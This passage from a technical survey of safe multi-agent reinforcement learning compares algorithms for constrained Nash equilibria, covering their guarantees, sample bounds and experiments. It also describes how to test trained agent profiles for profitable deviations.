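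2. If the largest gain exceeds $\varepsilon/2$, the player with that gain switches to its new policy, and the others keep theirs.
3. If no gain exceeds $\varepsilon/2$, the method stops.

When the method stops, each player's computed response gains at most $\varepsilon/2$, and the best response gains at most $\varepsilon/2$ more, so the profile is an ε-approximate constrained Nash equilibrium. Every switch raises the potential by more than $\varepsilon/2$. With rewards between 0 and 1, one player's change of policy changes the potential by at most $H$, so no profile's potential is more than $nH$ above that of the starting profile. The method therefore stops after at most $2nH/\varepsilon$ switches, which is 240 for two players, six steps and an accuracy of 0.1.

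The feasible start matters because permitted switches preserve feasibility but cannot restore it. For example, in rock–paper–scissors with a required share of draws, two players who start by mixing evenly have no permitted response. Alatur and colleagues warn that the method can get stuck in the same way if the one-player solver returns policies that slightly exceed a limit.

One proposed method for finding a feasible starting point applies to games where each player controls its own state and every cost is a sum of the players' individual costs. Each player picks the policy that minimizes the largest of its own costs. This works for one constraint but can fail for several, even with a single player. Suppose action 1 incurs one unit of the first cost, action 2 incurs one unit of the second, and the limits are 0.2 and 0.9. Playing action 1 with probability 0.15 meets both limits, but under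 this method the player chooses each action half the time and exceeds the first limit. A single linear program over all the players' occupancy measures avoids the problem, because the flow equations and the summed costs are linear in those measures.

### The price of not knowing the transitions

When the players do not know the transition probabilities, they need data and slack. Let $\zeta$ be the margin by which every player can get below the limit, whatever the others do. If the players have a simulator that samples the next state for any state and action, Alatur and colleagues bound the number of samples by

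$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{n\,|S|\,H^8 \sum_i |A_i|}{\varepsilon^3 \zeta^2}\right),$$

where $|S|$ and $|A_i|$ count states and player $i$'s actions, and the notation hides logarithms (a smaller term is left out here). The bound depends on the sum of the players' action counts instead of their product, because each computation concerns one player. It covers a single constraint, since the one-player solvers that they plug in handle only one.

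A rough calculation explains the powers of $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$. A solver that estimates costs to within an error $\tau$ has to aim $\tau$ below the limit. By the mixing argument, it can do so by giving a slack policy a weight of about $\tau/\zeta$, which loses up to $H\tau/\zeta$ in reward. Keeping this loss below $\varepsilon$ requires $\tau \approx \varepsilon\zeta/H$, and estimating a cost to that accuracy takes on the order of $1/\tau^2$ samples. The samples needed for each one-player problem therefore scale as $1/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, and the number of rounds adds another factor of $1/\varepsilon$.

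Without a simulator, the players can learn only by playing, and Alatur and colleagues want them to stay within the limit while they do so. The leading term becomes

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{n\,|S|^2 H^{10} \sum_i |A_i|}{\varepsilon^5 c^2}\right).$$

Here each player needs access to a safe policy with margin $c \le \zeta$ against any feasible policies of the others, so that it has something safe to try first. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* compares this $\varepsilon^{-5}$ bound with the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ bound that a similar method achieves without constraints. With a simulator, the constrained bound is also of order $\varepsilon^{-3}$, so the extra factor of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ comes from exploring safely, not from the constraint alone.

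These bounds are far too large to use as sample sizes in practice. In the grid world where two agents must keep their expected collisions below 0.1, the horizon is 6 and $\zeta$ can be at most 0.1. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, even the simulator bound is about $7 \times 10^{14}$ samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The experiments instead gave the algorithm the true transitions. In the grid world, averaged over 20 runs, the possible gains fell to zero within five rounds, while the expected number of collisions rose from 0 to about 0.1. One agent ended up randomising between two routes with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9.

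The other experiment, a congestion game with eight agents, is a weaker test. The agents incur the cost only at the first step, and only if play starts in an "unsafe" state, which happens half the time. On that description, the expected cost cannot exceed the limit of 0.5 whatever the agents do. Alatur and colleagues also note that this game may not be a potential game.

### Learning at the same time

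Coordinate ascent requires players to hold still while others compute. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* gives a method in which all players update at once, each seeing only the state, its own actions and rewards, and one cost that all players share. It replaces the original problem with a series of easier ones. Given the current profile $\pi^t$, the next one should approximately solve

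$$\max_\pi\ \Phi(\pi) - \frac{1}{2\eta}\|\pi-\pi^t\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) + \frac{1}{2\eta}\|\pi-\pi^t\|^2 \le \kappa - \beta,$$

where $\beta$ is a small safety margin. For small enough $\eta$, the squared distance outweighs the curvature of $\Phi$ and $C$, so the feasible set is convex and the solution is unique.

No player knows $\Phi$, but its slope in player $i$'s policy equals the slope of player $i$'s own reward. The players can therefore climb it together without exchanging policies:

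1. Every player estimates the shared cost of the current profile.
2. If the cost is below $\kappa-\beta$ plus a tolerance that shrinks over time, each player moves its policy in the direction that raises its own reward. Otherwise, each moves in the direction that lowers the cost. In both cases, a further term pulls the policy back towards $\pi_i^t$.
3. After many such moves, the players draw one of the later moves that met the tolerance, and the policies at that move become $\pi^{t+1}$.

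All players have to draw the same move in step 3 and run the same algorithm, so some coordination remains.

With exact gradients, the method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rounds of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ moves each, or $\varepsilon^{-4}$ moves in total. With gradients estimated from play, it needs about $\varepsilon^{-7}$ samples. The theorem guarantees that some profile in the sequence is an ε-approximate constrained equilibrium (in expectation, when the players use samples), but it may not be the last profile, which the algorithm returns.

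The proof must show that a local optimum of a joint problem is an equilibrium. At a local optimum, there is a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the shared cost such that no player can raise $V_i - \lambda C$ by a small change in its own policy. When the other players' policies are fixed, maximizing $V_i - \lambda C$ is an ordinary decision problem without constraints. If play starts in every state with positive probability, a policy that no small change improves is optimal for this problem, so no deviation that respects the limit can raise $V_i$. The joint problem's duality gap does not affect the argument because it uses duality for only one player at a time.

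The method needs a strictly feasible start and a uniform version of the Slater condition. For every strictly feasible profile, however close to the constraint limit, there must be a nearby profile that still has a fixed margin $\zeta$ after a penalty for its squared distance is subtracted. The two squares that touch at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ violate this condition because, near the shared corner, every profile with a sizeable margin is too far away. The updates could therefore stall near that corner.

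Two simulations used estimated gradients. In the first, groups of two, four or eight factories choose between clean and dirty production and must meet a minimum output. In the second, small electricity producers decide how much to sell, subject to a limit on total supply. Play approached an equilibrium in both, but the factories met the output requirement only approximately, and the electricity producers met the supply limit only on average. The theory does not cover players with different cost functions, because it requires every player to be able to tell whether the common limit is met.

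### A barrier at the limit

Jordan and Kamgarpour improved the rate to $\varepsilon^{-3}$ in 2026 for static games, in which each player chooses a point from a convex set. They write the shared constraints as $g_j(x) \ge 0$ and assume that rewards and constraint functions are concave in each player's own choice. Each player adds a logarithmic barrier to its reward and climbs the slope of

$$u_i(x) + \eta \sum_j \log g_j(x).$$

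The barrier falls towards minus infinity as any $g_j$ approaches zero, which pushes the players away from the constraint limits. All players add the same term, so the game still has a potential, and their simultaneous updates amount to one gradient step on a single function.

A gradient step could still jump over the barrier, so the step size shrinks with the smallest margin $\beta_t = \min_j g_j(x^t)$. It is

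$$\gamma_t = \min\left\{\frac{\beta_t}{2nL^2},\ \Big(M\sqrt n + \frac{2\eta M b}{\beta_t} + \frac{4\eta L^2 b}{\beta_t^2}\Big)^{-1}\right\},$$

where $b$ is the number of constraints, and $L$ and $M$ bound the slopes and curvatures of the rewards and constraints. Every player observes the constraint values, so all of them can compute the same step size without communicating. Every profile along the way satisfies every constraint, which matters if the constraints describe safety during learning.

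How good is the profile where the barrier and the rewards balance? For any permitted deviation $x_i'$, concavity gives

$$u_i(x_i',x_{-i}) - u_i(x) \le \eta \sum_j \frac{g_j(x) - g_j(x_i',x_{-i})}{g_j(x)} \le \eta b,$$

so a player can gain at most $\eta$ per constraint. Jordan and Kamgarpour therefore set $\eta = \varepsilon$. The choice also explains the rate. Near a binding limit the margin settles at a size proportional to $\varepsilon$, the last term in the step-size formula grows like $1/\varepsilon$, and the steps shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Similar methods without constraints need on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps, and the shorter steps add a factor of $1/\varepsilon$.

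The starting profile must be strictly feasible because the barrier has no finite value at or beyond a constraint limit. The proof also assumes that near every boundary, some direction of bounded length increases the nearly binding constraint functions at a minimum rate. Without such a direction, the barrier might fail to push the players back, and the steps could shrink towards zero. The gap in the existence proof for general games does not affect this result, since a potential game with a feasible profile has an equilibrium. As with the proximal method, the guarantee is for some profile in the sequence, and it requires exact gradients.

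In one of the two simulations, two players choose efforts between 0 and 1 whose product may not exceed 0.15, so the feasible set is not convex. The other is the five-player routing game described earlier, with an added limit of 7 on a second link and each player starting at half a unit. In both cases, the possible gains from deviating fell to zero, and every profile along the way stayed within the limits. The routing game has a convex feasible set, so only the effort game tests the more general theory.

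This framework covers constrained Markov games that have a potential and only one state, with action probabilities as the players' choices. In games with more states, a player's reward may not be concave in its policy, and Jordan and Kamgarpour leave that case open. Their rate therefore does not replace the older $\varepsilon^{-4}$ result for Markov games.

### Different methods, different equilibria

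The two-player game with a duality gap shows that these methods can converge to different points. Both players earn $3 - p - q + 3pq$, where $p$ and $q$ are their probabilities of choosing action 2, and $pq$ may not exceed $\tfrac12$. Suppose both start at $\tfrac12$. If player 1 moves first in coordinate ascent, it moves to $p = 1$, which brings $pq$ to its limit. Raising $q$ would then increase the reward but violate the constraint, so the method stops with a reward of 3.

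If both players climb at once, symmetry keeps $p$ and $q$ equal, and they approach $p = q = 1/\sqrt2$. These are the best independent policies, with a reward of about 3.09. With a barrier weight of 0.01, $p$ and $q$ both settle near 0.703, and either player could still gain exactly 0.01.

The simultaneous methods end at profiles where each constraint has the same Lagrange multiplier for every player. In the barrier method, this multiplier is $\eta/g_j(x)$. The methods can't end at $(1, \tfrac12)$, because player 2 would keep increasing its coordinate at any multiplier below 2, while player 1 would reduce its own at any multiplier above 1. No method guarantees the best equilibrium, however. If both players start below $\tfrac13$, all three methods lead them towards always choosing action 1, with a reward of 3.

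### Approximate potentials

Das and Eksin extend coordinate ascent to discounted games with an α-potential, which records each player's gains up to an error of $\alpha$. The players estimate their rewards from simulated play, compute best responses with a one-player learning algorithm, and let the player with the largest estimated gain switch if that gain exceeds $\varepsilon/2$. Each estimate is accurate to within $\varepsilon/8$ with high probability, so the true gain is above $\varepsilon/4$, and the potential rises by more than $\varepsilon/4 - \alpha$. This is positive only if $\varepsilon > 4\alpha$. With rewards between −1 and 1, the number of switches is then at most

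$$\frac{4n\big(\alpha + \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\big)}{\varepsilon - 4\alpha}.$$

When $\alpha$ is large, the guarantee is vacuous. In rock–paper–scissors, $\alpha$ is at least 1.5, so the theorem applies only to $\varepsilon > 6$, which is more than any player can gain by deviating.

The factor of 4 comes from the acceptance rule, and a stricter rule removes it. Suppose all value estimates and computed responses are accurate to within $\tau$, and a player switches only if its estimated gain exceeds $\varepsilon - 3\tau$. The true gain is then above $\varepsilon - 5\tau$, so the potential rises if $\tau \le (\varepsilon-\alpha)/5$. When the method stops, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$. The method works for every $\varepsilon > \alpha$, the range for which Das and Eksin prove that approximate equilibria exist. However, the number of switches grows as $\varepsilon$ approaches $\alpha$.

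They assume a feasible start, a known $\alpha$ and a Slater margin, for the same reasons as in coordinate ascent. They allow several constraints but define the margin for each one separately. A player might then need a different policy to get below each limit and have no single policy with slack in all the constraints, which is the kind of policy a one-player learner would use. They report no simulations.

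### Zero-sum games with separate states and a common budget

Zero-sum games lose their advantage when each player has its own constraints that depend on both players' strategies. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a class that keeps it. Each player controls and observes only its own state, and the players share a budget to which each contributes separately:

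$$g(\nu_1) + h(\nu_2) \le b.$$

Here $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are the players' occupancy measures, and $g$ and $h$ are linear. Because the states evolve independently, the reward $r(\nu_1,\nu_2)$ is linear in each player's measure, and the feasible pairs form a convex set.

Because the players contribute separately to the constraint, the game also stays zero-sum when a penalty with weight $\lambda$ is added. The player who minimises $r$ faces $r + \lambda g(\nu_1)$, and the player who maximises it faces $r - \lambda h(\nu_2)$. Both can use the single function $r + \lambda g(\nu_1) - \lambda h(\nu_2)$, because neither can influence the term it adds to their own objective. The method therefore covers limits on shared power or money, but not limits on collisions, which can't be split into separate contributions.

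The algorithm repeats four steps in every episode:

1. Using the rewards and costs from the last episode, each player takes a gradient step in its occupancy measure at the current price. It searches over all measures that are consistent with the transitions observed so far.
2. The price rises by the amount that the two measures exceed the budget, or falls if they are below it.
3. Both players run the resulting policies for one episode of $L$ steps.
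4. Whenever the visits to some state-action pair have doubled, the players update their estimates of the transitions.

The rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, but the costs must vary at random around fixed averages, since no algorithm could otherwise keep both regret and violations low. With state sets $X$ and $Y$ and action sets $A$ and $B$, regret and total violation after $T$ episodes are both at most

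$$\tilde O\big((|X|+|Y|)\,L\sqrt{T(|A|+|B|)}\big).$$

The averages per episode therefore shrink like $1/\sqrt T$, so halving them takes four times as many episodes. The method can start from infeasible policies because it allows violations during learning. It assumes only that some pair of policies stays strictly within the budget, which keeps the Lagrange multiplier bounded. The violation measure sums the amounts over and under budget, so an episode under budget can offset one over budget.

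The regret bound of Ding and colleagues does not imply that the policies approach an equilibrium. They define regret by pairing each player's actual policies with a fixed equilibrium policy of the opponent. In matching pennies, where one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ, the equilibrium is for both to mix evenly, and every strategy earns the same against an even mix. The regret is therefore zero whatever the players do, even if both always show heads.

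### Equilibria as the minima of one program

An older approach looks for equilibria directly from known transitions, without learning. Singh and Hemachandra consider two-player games in which one player controls all transitions, and games in which each player controls its own state. In both, a player's best responses solve a linear program, whose dual bounds its value. Singh and Hemachandra combine all these programs and their duals into one problem and minimise the sum of the gaps between each program's value and its dual's. This sum is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the stationary equilibria.

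The corridor with a limit on player 1 alone is a small example. The combined program is to minimise

$$\big[\lambda\delta + \mu - x_1\big] + \big[\nu - (2x_1-1)\,x_2\big]$$

subject to

$$x_1x_2 \le \delta,\qquad \lambda x_2 + \mu \ge 1,\qquad \nu \ge 2x_1 - 1,$$

with $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1 and the prices $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\nu$ non-negative. For $\delta = 0.1$, the equilibrium $(0.5, 0.2)$ gives zero with $\lambda = 5$, the price found earlier. At the feasible profile $(0.1, 1)$, the smallest possible sum is 0.8, which is what player 2 would gain by staying out. The sum always bounds the players' combined gains from permitted deviations, so a feasible point with a sum of 0.01 is a 0.01-approximate equilibrium, however one finds it. At $\delta = 0$, where the game has no equilibrium, the sum can come arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it, and $\lambda$ grows without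 bound.

This turns the search for an equilibrium into an optimisation problem, but one that is still hard to solve. The program is not convex because its objective and some of its constraints contain products of unknowns, so a local solver may stop at a point where the sum is positive. If neither player's constraints depend on the other's strategy, the program's constraints become linear and its objective quadratic. Some algorithms find the minimum of such a quadratic program in finitely many steps, but the problem remains PPAD-hard because this class of games includes all two-player matrix games.

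Computing an equilibrium is no longer hard if the game is also zero-sum, because the products in the objective cancel and leave a linear program and its dual. This applies to single-controller games in which the other player has only subscription constraints, and to games with independent states and separate constraints.

### Independent states with unknown transitions

Independent states also help when each player observes only its own state, action and payoff, which is the setting of *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026). Earlier algorithms for such games required either known transitions or episodes in which all players kept their policies fixed and signalled to each other when to update. Etesami's algorithm learns from one continuing run. At every step, each player records one transition, estimates how its payoff depends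 on its occupancy measure, and takes one gradient step within the set of measures consistent with its data. The player revises this set only when the number of visits to one of its own state-action pairs reaches the next power of two.

For arbitrary rewards, the average regret against any fixed stationary policy falls as $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, so play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. The constants depend on how long each player takes to visit its own states, not on the size of the joint state space. With ten players and ten states each, there are 100 local states but ten billion joint states. Nash equilibria remain hard to find even with independent states, since one-state games are a special case. Etesami therefore assumes variational stability, which roughly means that from every profile the players' payoff gradients point, on balance, towards the equilibrium.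 The policies themselves then converge to an approximate stationary equilibrium, but the result gives no bound on how long this takes.

Etesami's game has no cost constraints. An extension looks plausible for a cap that depends only on a player's own states and actions, like the power limit of a mobile phone, because it would only remove part of that player's set of occupancy measures. The player would still need slack to respect the cap while its estimates of the transitions are uncertain. Constraints that couple the players would be harder, since a player who sees only its own state cannot tell which of its policies satisfy them given the other players' current policies.

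### Comparison

| Method | Games | Main requirements | Guarantee | Are the limits met during the search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate ascent, Alatur and colleagues | Potential games with shared constraints | Feasible start; Slater margin if transitions are unknown | ε-equilibrium after at most $2nH/\varepsilon$ switches; $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples with a simulator, $\varepsilon^{-5}$ without | Yes, with high probability if transitions are unknown |
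| Proximal updates, *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* | Potential games with one shared cost | Strictly feasible start; uniform Slater condition | Some profile is an ε-equilibrium; $\varepsilon^{-4}$ updates with exact gradients, $\varepsilon^{-7}$ samples | Not always |
| Logarithmic barrier, Jordan and Kamgarpour | Static potential games with shared constraints | Strictly feasible start; a way back from every boundary; exact gradients | Some profile is an ε-equilibrium; $\varepsilon^{-3}$ updates | Yes |
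| Best responses in turn, Das and Eksin | Games with an α-potential and shared constraints | Feasible start; Slater margin; known $\alpha$ | ε-equilibrium with high probability, for $\varepsilon > 4\alpha$ | Yes, by every policy the players adopt |
| Learning with a price, Ding and colleagues | Two-player zero-sum games with independent states and an additive budget | Some profile with slack | Regret and total violation of order $\sqrt T$ | Not always |
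| Combined program, Singh and Hemachandra | Single-controller games; games with independent states | Known model | Equilibria are the points with value zero; a linear program in some zero-sum cases | Does not apply |
| Online learning, Etesami | Games with independent states and no cost constraints | Every player keeps visiting all its own states | Coarse correlated equilibrium, with average regret of order $1/\sqrt T$; Nash under variational stability | Does not apply |

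## What safe multi-agent reinforcement learning delivers in practice

Practitioners rarely use the algorithms with convergence proofs. They train neural networks by trial and error on simulated robots, vehicles or game characters, which have far more states than those algorithms can handle. The trained agents usually violate their constraints much less often than agents trained for reward alone, but in some tasks they still violate them in most runs. Nearly all of this work concerns teams that share a single reward, and published evaluations almost never check whether an agent could gain by changing its policy alone.

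### Updating one agent at a time

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba et al., 2021) introduced MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which later work still uses as baselines. The agents share one reward, but each has its own costs, which depend on the state and that agent's action. No agent may push another over a cost limit, so the constraints are in effect shared.

The agents update in random order, and each takes account of the new policies of those before it. To keep an update safe before anyone has tried it, Gu and colleagues use a bound on how much a cost can change. If the profile changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, then

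$$C_i(\pi') \le C_i(\pi) + L_i(\pi_i') + \nu_i \sum_k D(\pi_k, \pi_k'), \qquad \nu_i = \frac{4\gamma \max |A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$L_i$ estimates the effect of agent $i$'s own change, assuming that play visits each state as often as before, and the last term covers the error in that assumption. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two policies in the state where it is largest. $A_i$ is the extra long-run cost of an action compared with the current policy's average. Costs here are discounted totals, without the factor $1-\gamma$.

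Each agent maximises a similar estimate of the team's reward under two restrictions. The bound on its own costs must stay within its limits, and its policy may move by at most a distance $\delta$, which is small enough to keep the other agents within their limits. So if the first profile is feasible, every later one is too, and the reward never falls.

This allows only tiny steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest $A_i$ of 1, $\nu_i$ is 39,600. If some other agent is 1 below its limit, $\delta$ is at most about 0.000025, and no action's probability can change by more than about 0.4 percentage points per round. The updates can also stall. If one agent is exactly at its limit and has no reason to change its own policy, $\delta$ is zero for all the others. They then cannot change their policies, even if a change would raise the team's reward without affecting anyone's costs. The theorem therefore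 does not imply convergence to an equilibrium, and Li and Azizan (2024) point out in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* that Gu and colleagues give no convergence guarantee.

### From the theorem to the code

The implemented version of MACPO departs from the theorem in several ways:

- It limits the average distance between old and new policies over sampled states, instead of the largest distance over all states.
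- It drops the terms with $\nu_i$, and it replaces $\delta$ with a fixed number. Nothing in an agent's update then protects the other agents' limits.
- It replaces rewards and costs with linear approximations, estimated from samples.
- It can start from a profile that breaks the limits, which the theorem excludes.

An update can therefore produce an infeasible policy. If it does and there is a single constraint, the code takes a step that only lowers the cost.

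MAPPO-Lagrangian replaces the constraints with Lagrange multipliers. At the start of each agent's update, it resets the multipliers to zero and then takes a fixed number of gradient steps, five in the experiments. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this can be too few early in training. They claim the theoretical guarantees for both methods in their abstract, but *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that MAPPO-Lagrangian does not guarantee hard constraints.

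Gu and colleagues tested both methods on simulated robots whose joints they divided among several agents. In one task, a four-legged robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever it topples or comes within 1.8 metres of a wall. Both methods brought costs close to zero, while the unconstrained methods far exceeded the limits. Both also lost some reward, and neither beat the best unconstrained method on any task. Later comparisons are less favourable to MACPO. In Li and Azizan's tests, it did not reliably avoid violations even with the simplest robot.

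### Two systems from 2026

When three robots carry a load into an obstacle, a shared cost shows that they failed but not which of them should have acted differently. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, therefore give each agent its own cost. The shared cost of a run is its worst violation, added up in increments as the violation reaches new peaks. They differentiate through a simulator to find how strongly each agent's action influences the outcome, then assign costs in proportion to that influence, so that the agents' costs average to the increment. If an increment is 0.2 and the three influences are in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, the agents' costs are 0.36, 0.18 and 0.06. The Lagrange multiplier still responds to the shared cost.

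The method measures only the size of an agent's influence, not its direction, so an agent that steers the load away from the obstacle can be penalised as much as one that steers towards it. Dividing the penalty also gives agents different objectives, whereas the same penalty weight on a shared cost would have them all optimise the same one. Learning can therefore settle on a profile that is not even a local optimum for the team.

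In the transport task, three agents push a load around obstacles to a goal. Zheng and colleagues compare SafeDiSTL with MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MAPPO, which ignores costs. The results are averages over six training runs.

| Obstacles | Method | Reward | Reached the goal | No violation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MAPPO | 134 | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| 1 | MACPO | 49 | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |
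| 1 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 105 | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| 1 | SafeDiSTL | 126 | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |
| 3 | MAPPO | 106 | 17.9% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 3 | MACPO | 49 | 0% | 7.5% | 0% |
| 3 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 99 | 17.1% | 21.2% | 2.2% |
| 3 | SafeDiSTL | 104 | 13.1% | 17.4% | 3.5% |

With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL succeeded safely about four times as often as the next best method, which ignores the constraints. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL broke the limit in more than 80% of runs. In a second task, four agents had to stay within communication range of each other while passing through two gaps. SafeDiSTL reached the goal without a violation in 44% of runs and broke the limit in 45%. Its best results were in a traffic network with a cap on the number of vehicles in the centre, where it kept 71% of MAPPO's throughput and cut the time above the cap to 0.3% of MAPPO's. The two constrained baselines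 reduced violations about as much but kept less than half of the throughput.

In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) introduce CA-MAMBA, a system meant to reduce the real experience that training needs. It learns a simulator of the environment, including its costs, and trains the agents mostly on simulated runs. One Lagrange multiplier weights the team's cost. They tested it on battles in the video game StarCraft, where the cost counts lost soldiers, with 24 combinations of battle and casualty limit. After 100,000 steps of real play, CA-MAMBA had lower costs than both MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 23 of the 24. But it met none of the limits of zero and only 5 of the 12 limits above zero. MAPPO-Lagrangian met 8 of those 12 with 50 times as much real play.

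One battle of eight soldiers against eight shows how much depends on the price. With no price on losses, the team lost about 5.3 soldiers and won 63% of battles. With the learned price it lost about 2.1 and won 95%. A fixed price of 5 made the agents avoid combat altogether, and they won nothing. (They also incurred the full cost of 8, because the cost counts survivors too if any enemies remain.)

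### A team optimum is a different target

All these systems are trained to maximise one reward for the whole team within the limits. If the limits are shared, a profile that achieves the maximum is also a constrained Nash equilibrium, by the argument for potential games. But training may stop at a worse equilibrium or at none. Methods that use Lagrange multipliers are also subject to the duality gap, as Shmueli and Shperberg acknowledge.

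When robots have a single owner, incentives matter little because no robot has aims of its own. An equilibrium test is still useful, because if one agent could raise the team's reward by changing only its own policy within the constraints, the team is not at its optimum. Incentives do matter for cars from competing manufacturers, and a result about one shared reward does not establish whether each manufacturer would want to keep its trained policy.

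### How to test a trained profile

The definition of equilibrium suggests a direct test. For each agent $i$, estimate

$$G_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i' \in F_i(\pi_{-i})} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi),$$

the most that the agent could gain by a permitted deviation. This takes four steps:

1. Run the trained profile many times, and compare every average cost with its limit.
2. Freeze the policies of all agents except $i$, which leaves agent $i$ with a one-player problem.
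3. Solve this problem under the limits that bind agent $i$.
4. Measure the reward and costs of the solution on fresh runs, and report both the gain and any excess over the limits. Then repeat for the next agent.

In a small game with known transitions, a linear program computes the possible gain exactly. In a large game, step 3 means training a new neural network against the frozen agents, and the result is only a lower bound on the possible gain, since better training might find more. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) describes a careful version of this training step for games without constraints. It trains three deviating policies by different methods, with 50,000 runs each, and keeps the best.

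In one such test, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained opponents that learned to exploit even an agent based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), a trained deviator scored at least 42% against copies of a network that imitated the paper's Diplomacy program, where an equal share among seven players is about 14%. Researchers can check the test itself by running it on a game with a known equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this in small games and found slightly negative gains, so the deviator came close to the best response but did not reach it.

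With constraints, an agent's gain from switching to its best permitted response can be negative if the current profile is infeasible, because the agent gives up reward when it returns to its limit. In the corridor with $\delta = 0.1$ and a limit on player 1 alone, player 1's best permitted response at the profile $(1, 0.6)$ is to enter with probability 1/6. Its gain is about −0.83, while player 2 could gain 0.4. Garrido-Merchán gives the sum of all agents' gains, often called NashConv, as the usual measure for general games. Here the sum is about −0.43, although player 1 is at six times its limit and player 2 wants to deviate. Results tables therefore need separate columns for gains and violations, with one entry per agent.

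The measured gain can also depend heavily on how strictly the deviator respects the limit. At the corridor's equilibrium for $\delta = 0.1$, a deviator that overshoots the limit by 0.001 gains 0.005. For $\delta = 0.001$, the same overshoot lets player 1 enter every time and gain 0.5.

### What published evaluations report

Evaluations of constrained teams generally report rewards and violations. Gu and colleagues, Li and Azizan, Zheng and colleagues, and Shmueli and Shperberg all report these, but not what a single agent could gain by deviating. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) likewise reports the share of agents that stay safe throughout a run and the share that also reach their goals. Alatur and colleagues measured gains from permitted deviations, but in games small enough to solve exactly. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent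 Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) reports the largest gain over 60 test cases for learned policies, but in games without safety constraints.

The closest thing to an equilibrium test for learned policies with safety requirements comes from *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which two four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The method, S2C, first trains a safety filter that replaces any action it predicts to be unsafe, and then trains the robots to win with the filter in place.

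Wu and colleagues prove that with perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game among safe policies. The filter avoids the existence problems of constrained games because the actions it permits depend only on the current state, not on the opponent's policy. But the theorem covers only states from which a robot can keep itself safe whatever its opponent does.

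In simulation, the strongest opponent in a fixed pool won against S2C by a net 11% of games, compared with 54% to 75% against the other methods. The pool contained only policies from the nine methods compared. Wu and colleagues did not train a new opponent to beat S2C, so the true figure could be higher. They also tested the robot against a person, and it succeeded in seven of ten rounds as attacker and seven of ten as defender.

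The same trials show why a low violation rate is no evidence of equilibrium. A robot trained with constrained policy optimisation, the single-agent method behind MACPO, defended for ten rounds without violations. It never stopped the human attacker, because it crossed the field without challenging them. The two neighbours with their dykes are a simpler case. If both make full effort, neither constraint is close to its limit, yet either neighbour would gain by stopping work. The violation rate measures what happens under the trained policies, but whether those policies form an equilibrium also depends on how each agent would fare if it switched to a different one.

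### Where practice departs from the theory

Most of the theory in earlier sections assumes that agents see the full state and can use any stationary policy. In practice, each agent usually sees only part of the state. In the earlier example, an agent reaches state 2 with probability $p$ and takes a risk there with probability $q$. If the two states look the same to the agent and it has no memory, $p$ and $q$ must be equal, so it reaches state 2 with probability $p$ and takes the risk with probability $p^2$. The average of the cases $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ would need both of these probabilities to be ½, but $p^2$ is ¼ when $p$ is ½. The set of possible occupancy measures is therefore no longer convex, and Lagrange multipliers can fail even for one agent. Memory and communication both help, but agents may come to depend on communication. When Shmueli and Shperberg had the agents controlling a simulated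 two-legged robot act without messages, the average reward fell from 2,527 to 982. The average cost rose from 17 to 64, above the limit of 25, though it varied widely between training runs.

Learned costs can be wrong in a consistent direction. CA-MAMBA's simulator predicted too little cost in 17 of 18 training runs, by about a third in the two settings for which Shmueli and Shperberg give averages. They derive a safety margin that would cover such errors over 14 simulated steps,

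$$13.1\,\epsilon_c + 83.2\,c_{\max}\,\epsilon_P,$$

where $\epsilon_c$ bounds the average error in the predicted cost per step, $\epsilon_P$ bounds the average error in the transition probabilities, and $c_{\max}$ is the range of possible costs per step. The margin is useless in practice. Once $\epsilon_P$ exceeds 0.16, it is larger than the biggest error that any simulator could make, and the data give no bound that tight. CA-MAMBA therefore sets its price from the costs of real runs. This corrects for a simulator that underestimates all costs by the same factor, but not for one that cannot tell which actions are dangerous.

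Agents also violate constraints during training. On a four-legged robot task with a cost limit of 25, CA-MAMBA's average cost was 83 after 800,000 steps and 17 after a million. Whether the final policy appears to meet the limit can therefore depend on when training stops. If the training uses a physical robot, the earlier violations happen in the real world.

### Average limits and limits on every run

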